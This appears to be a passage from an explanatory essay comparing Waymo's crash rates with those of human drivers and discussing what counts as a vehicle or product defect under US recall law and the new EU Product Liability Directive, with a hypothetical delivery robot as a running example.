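| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
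| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, its researchers divide police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles by the miles those vehicles drove in the same areas, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because some districts are more dangerous than others.

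The human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles also includes an upward adjustment, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, luck could have played a part. But even 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the usual 95% range for a count of three, would be 85% fewer than the human figure. Deaths alone are too rare to compare, because at the average American rate human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance.

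Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by city and type of crash. It had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which include people driving into the back of a Waymo.

The comparison has weaknesses. Waymo makes it itself, though it publishes the data so others can check them. Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates called the data in an earlier edition, which covered 170 million miles, incomplete. The human average in the table includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would do better than that average. Because the human figures leave out freeways, the comparison can't be used to assess the DMV's complaint about freeway construction zones.

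It also counts only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents, so they would not add to these rates, even though each one put workers in the lane at risk. A car that blocks a flooded street would not add to them either.

Even crashes in unusual conditions could disappear in the average. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 takes a car through such conditions, and that it has injury crashes there at 100 times the human average, or 377 per million miles. Using the same sum as for the delivery robot's wet and dry floors, the overall rate is

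0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 377 ≈ 0.71

per million miles, which is still 81% below the human rate. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for an ordinary trip across town should care mostly about the average. A road worker standing behind a row of cones has reason to care about the 377.

### What counts as a defect in American vehicle law

In most of these cases, the software ran as Waymo had written it. For example, the recalled software for responding to school buses moved the car because it had calculated that the car was in the way. Waymo still had to treat this as a possible safety defect, because under American law a defect depends on how the vehicle performs.

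The federal vehicle safety statute defines a defect to include "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". A defect is related to safety if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. Because the definition of a defect is circular, courts have had to interpret it. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court considered wheels that had collapsed on pickup trucks, which General Motors blamed on owners overloading the trucks, often with heavy camper bodies. The court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including failures from abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee but excluding those from ordinary ageing and wear. It also held that the regulator can prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without identifying an engineering mistake.

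Under this test, it doesn't matter whether a machine met its specification. If the delivery robot were a road vehicle, its maker could not defend it by showing that it always braked at 0.6 metres. The regulator would need to show that the robot kept hitting people on floors it could be expected to encounter, and that the risk was unreasonable.

Waymo's recall forms fit this approach. Each one lists the share of cars with the defect as 100%, since every car had the software, and the cause is left blank or marked as not reported. The flood report describes one car on one day. One failed wheel would hardly be a significant number of failures, but any other car in the fleet would probably have driven into the same water because it ran the same software.

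Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, so the number of recalls depends on their decisions as well as on their cars. Once a manufacturer has reported a safety defect, it may not sell the affected vehicle or equipment until it has applied the remedy. NHTSA reminded Waymo of this rule in a letter about the gates and chains, but the rule has little effect on a company that keeps its cars instead of selling them.

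All the Waymo recalls described here concern cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, waited or stayed out. None concerns the cars that stood still in the power cut or the floods, presumably because a stationary car less obviously poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. It can still cause harm, for instance by delaying an ambulance.

A recall by another operator, General Motors' Cruise, shows how hard it can be to choose between moving and stopping. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as its software required after certain collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over is often the safest response to a crash, but the software did not allow for someone under the car. Cruise recalled the software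 on 950 cars.

### What counts as a defect in European liability law

European law uses the word "defective" to decide whether a maker must compensate someone for harm. The main rules are in the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a directive from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Until then the old rules apply, and they will continue to govern products already on the market.

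Under the new directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, but does have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. To judge what people may expect, a court has to consider all the circumstances, including:

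- how the maker presented the product, including its instructions
- its reasonably foreseeable use
- the effect of any ability to go on learning after it is sold
- the safety requirements that apply to it
- any recall, or other action on safety by an authority or a company.

Suppose a delivery robot sold in 2027 hurts a visitor, and its manual says "dry corridors only". The maker can cite the manual, but under the directive's preamble a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble also counts some misuse as foreseeable, much as ISO 12100 does. Offices mop their floors, so a court would probably find that the visitor was entitled to expect the robot not to slide into people on a wet floor. The outcome would be less certain if the robot had slipped on cooking oil.

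One defence for makers is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed while the product was under the maker's control, although member states may restrict this defence. It would not help with a mopped floor, because cleaners already know about the problem. A maker that keeps control of its software through updates can't escape liability merely because the defect arose after the sale, if an update caused it or a missing safety update could have prevented it. But a product isn't defective just because the maker later releases a better one, so a patch alone doesn't prove a defect, either in court or in engineering.

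### The same collision under three definitions

| Definition | What makes something a defect | Does the wet-floor collision reveal one? |
|---|---|---|
| Wienke and Wrede's survey of robot developers | a real flaw in a component | no |
| American vehicle law, if it covered the robot | unreasonable risk in normal or foreseeable use | probably, if such collisions recur |
| New European directive | less safety than people are entitled to expect | probably |

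The legal definitions are broader than researchers' definitions because regulators and courts have different purposes. A regulator has to decide whether a risky vehicle can stay on the road, and a court has to decide who pays for an injury. Neither can dismiss a case just because every component worked, since the injury is the same either way.

The words "unreasonable" and "entitled to expect" in the legal definitions leave room for the same judgments about foreseeability and cost that engineers have to make.

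Calling a failure a defect also doesn't ensure that anyone usefully records the conditions behind it. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the flood recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the component as the electrical system, under autonomous driving. It mentions the water only in the subject line and the description, so an engineer who wants every recall that involved a flooded road has to search the text.
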